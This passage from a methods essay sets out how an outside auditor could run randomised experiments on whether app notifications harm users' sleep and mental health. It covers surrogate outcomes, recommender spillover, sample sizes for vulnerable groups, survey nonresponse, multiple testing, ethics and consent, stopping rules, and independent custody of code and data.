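*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities. Typical platform experiments last between three days and three months, but at least seven platforms have tested a single feature for longer. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues report that one Facebook experiment on the quantity of advertising ran for nine years. Companies can therefore run long holdouts when they want the answer, although these require maintenance and deprive the holdout group of any benefit from the feature.

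The early effect of a change can be the opposite of its long-term effect. When Facebook filtered notifications so that people got only the relevant ones, time spent on Facebook fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the control group. The experts at the workshop thought such reversals were rare, and Sigerson and colleagues cite a review of 200 Netflix tests in which decisions at two weeks and two months would have been the same 95 percent of the time. This is less reassuring for an auditor than for a company deciding whether to launch a feature, because two tests can lead to the same decision but give different estimates of the effect's size, and because the evidence concerns business outcomes.

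An alternative to waiting is a short-term stand-in, which researchers call a surrogate. The auditor measures sleep after four weeks and uses earlier data on sleep and depression to predict the effect on depression after a year. This depends on three strong assumptions:

- Notifications affect later depression only through sleep in the first four weeks.
- Nothing unrecorded, such as trouble at home, affects both sleep and depression in the earlier data.
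- The relationship between sleep and depression is the same in the new experiment as in the earlier data.

The first assumption is especially doubtful here, because the app will keep sending notifications after the four weeks. The second often fails too. In a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, standard methods for predicting long-term effects from ordinary records were often biased and sometimes got the direction of the effect wrong.

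Past experiments are a better source for the prediction than ordinary records, but Sigerson and colleagues say that many companies have too few long ones. Platforms also tend to stop obviously bad changes early, so they have less long-term data on the harmful changes that an auditor would most like to learn from. A confidence interval based on a stand-in can be misleadingly narrow because it leaves out any error in the assumptions. An auditor who uses a stand-in should keep at least a small holdout running to check the prediction.

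### Systems that learn during the test

The celebrity campaign lasted about a week, but late-night use in the treated group was still 3.6 percent higher in the eighth week after it. Luo and colleagues think the clips revealed an interest in celebrity videos that the recommender system had underestimated, and that the system responded by changing people's feeds. After the campaign, treated users got more videos about games, anime and sport. Luo and colleagues can't fully rule out that the clips simply made people like the app more.

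An experiment may retrain the system it is measuring, so an auditor should keep measuring for some weeks after the last notification. The control group may also be affected, because both groups usually share one model that learns from all users. Luo and colleagues expect that any such spillover made their estimates too small, but they think it was limited because the app had treated only a tenth of its users.

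A platform can prevent the spillover by running a separate copy of the model for each arm and training it only on that arm's data. Each copy then has less training data, so it may behave differently from the model the company would run for everyone. Freezing the model during the test is simpler, but the result applies to a system the company will soon replace. Freezing is probably good enough for a four-week test of the current system. It would be unrealistic in a year-long holdout, so the auditor should instead log every change to the system and describe the result as the combined effect of all the versions.

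### Small groups, missing answers and many outcomes

Suppose a vulnerable group makes up 2 percent of users. Notifications double its rate of serious sleep problems from 5 to 10 percent and harm nobody else. Across all users, the rate rises by only 0.1 percentage points, and detecting that rise takes about 750,000 people per arm. A test within the vulnerable group needs about 430 per arm.

The auditor can address this by naming the vulnerable group in advance and recruiting extra people from it. Identifying those people may require collecting information about their mental health. If the auditor finds a vulnerable group only by searching the results, a second experiment has to confirm the finding. Within any group, the average effect can still hide people whom the notification harms, as Kallus showed.

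Unanswered surveys can reverse a result. Suppose notifications raise the rate of serious sleep problems from 5.0 to 5.5 percent. In the none arm, 60 percent of people answer the questionnaire, regardless of how they sleep. In the targeted arm, 60 percent of people without a serious problem answer, but only 50 percent of those with one do. The auditor will find serious problems in 4.6 percent of respondents in the targeted arm and 5.0 percent in the none arm, so notifications will seem to reduce sleep problems.

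Equal dropout rates across arms are a good sign, but different kinds of people can still drop out of each arm. In the Columbia experiment, over 75 percent of participants remained in every arm after six weeks, and over half after nineteen, with no significant difference between arms. The auditor could calculate the full range of possible results without assuming anything about the missing answers, but this range is usually too wide to be useful. If 60 percent of people answer and 5 percent of them report a serious problem, the true rate could be anywhere from 3 to 43 percent.

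A more useful approach is to pick a random sample of the people who didn't answer and follow up with phone calls and payments, though this costs far more per answer. Wristbands that record sleep would avoid the need for a questionnaire, but participants would give up some privacy, and they can stop wearing the wristbands too.

Testing many outcomes can raise the chance of a false alarm, and the remedy depends on how the auditor will use the results. If an auditor tests five independent outcomes at the 5 percent level and reports harm when any of them gets significantly worse, the chance of a false alarm is 23 percent. Testing each at the 1 percent level lowers this to about 5 percent but requires about 50 percent more people.

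If the auditor will instead declare the notification acceptable only when all five harms are below their margins, Schultzberg and colleagues show that the auditor needs to correct the power but not the significance level. With 80 percent power for each outcome, a harmless notification would pass all five tests only 33 percent of the time. Raising the power to 96 percent for each outcome guarantees at least an 80 percent chance of passing all five, and requires about 86 percent more people. A company has good reason to want this larger sample, because without it a safe product could easily fail at least one test.

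### The ethics of randomising a suspected harm

A harm experiment can usually take away something the platform already does. Giving teenagers something harmful in order to measure the harm would be hard to justify. People in the targeted arm get the notifications they would have got anyway, and people in the none arm do not get them.

Withholding can have downsides too. Participants in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues knew less about the news after four weeks without Facebook. Someone in the none arm might miss a message from a friend in trouble, so the app should keep delivering urgent personal messages in every arm.

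The random arm is harder to defend, because it would wake some people whom the system would have left alone. A trial that randomizes every user has the same problem. For minors, the auditor should probably run only the none and targeted arms, and use adult volunteers to measure what targeting adds, although teenagers might respond differently. In New York, even the targeted arm will need verifiable parental consent for minors from January 2027.

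The other defensible option is to soften the intervention, for example by sending one notification instead of three. But a softer version can also do harm. In the sleep campaign, replacing midnight notifications with a friendly reminder to go to bed might keep people up later. The reminder should be tested in a separate arm and never replace the none arm.

Participants, and the parents of those who are minors, should know about the experiment and be able to withdraw from it. If participants also know which arm they are in, their expectations may influence their answers. According to LegalReader, Andy Stone of Meta said that Project Mercury began with a pilot to test whether its design could overcome this problem, and that the design could not. People are much less likely to notice a missing midnight notification than a deactivated account. The consent form can explain that the study changes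 the timing and number of notifications without telling people which version they will get.

The plan also needs a rule for stopping early if the harm is worse than expected. Checking for significance every week and stopping at the first positive result produces too many false alarms. With five equally spaced checks at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14 percent. An independent safety board should review the results on dates fixed in advance, using a threshold stricter than 5 percent at each review.

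### Who should hold the code and the data

A company that controls the whole experiment can stop it when the results look bad, as the school districts accuse Meta of doing. It can also choose the analysis after seeing the data. An outside body that the company can't dismiss, such as a university research team, should therefore write the code that assigns people to experimental groups. It should also keep the random seed so that anyone with authority can reproduce the assignment.

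The platform has to know which arm each participant is in to send or block notifications, but it doesn't need to know how they slept. Participants should send their questionnaires directly to the outside team, which uses coded identifiers to match each questionnaire to an arm. The analysts should see the arms labelled only A, B and C until they have finished writing the analysis. The regulator should hold a dated copy of the plan.

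The outside team also needs the platform's delivery logs to check that the none arm got no notifications and that the random and targeted arms got the same number. It should also count the people in each arm and compare the counts with the planned split, a standard check that Schultzberg and colleagues describe as a sample ratio mismatch test. If a coin flip was meant to split 62,400 people evenly and the arms contain 31,900 and 30,500, chance is an extremely unlikely explanation. The app may have lost the records of people who uninstalled it, and those may be the people whom the notifications bothered most.

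The company should be able to pause the test for a technical fault or an immediate danger to users, but it should have to give the safety board its reasons in writing. Only the board should be able to end the test permanently. The agreement should also commit the outside team to publishing the results, whatever they are, by a set date and without needing the company's approval.
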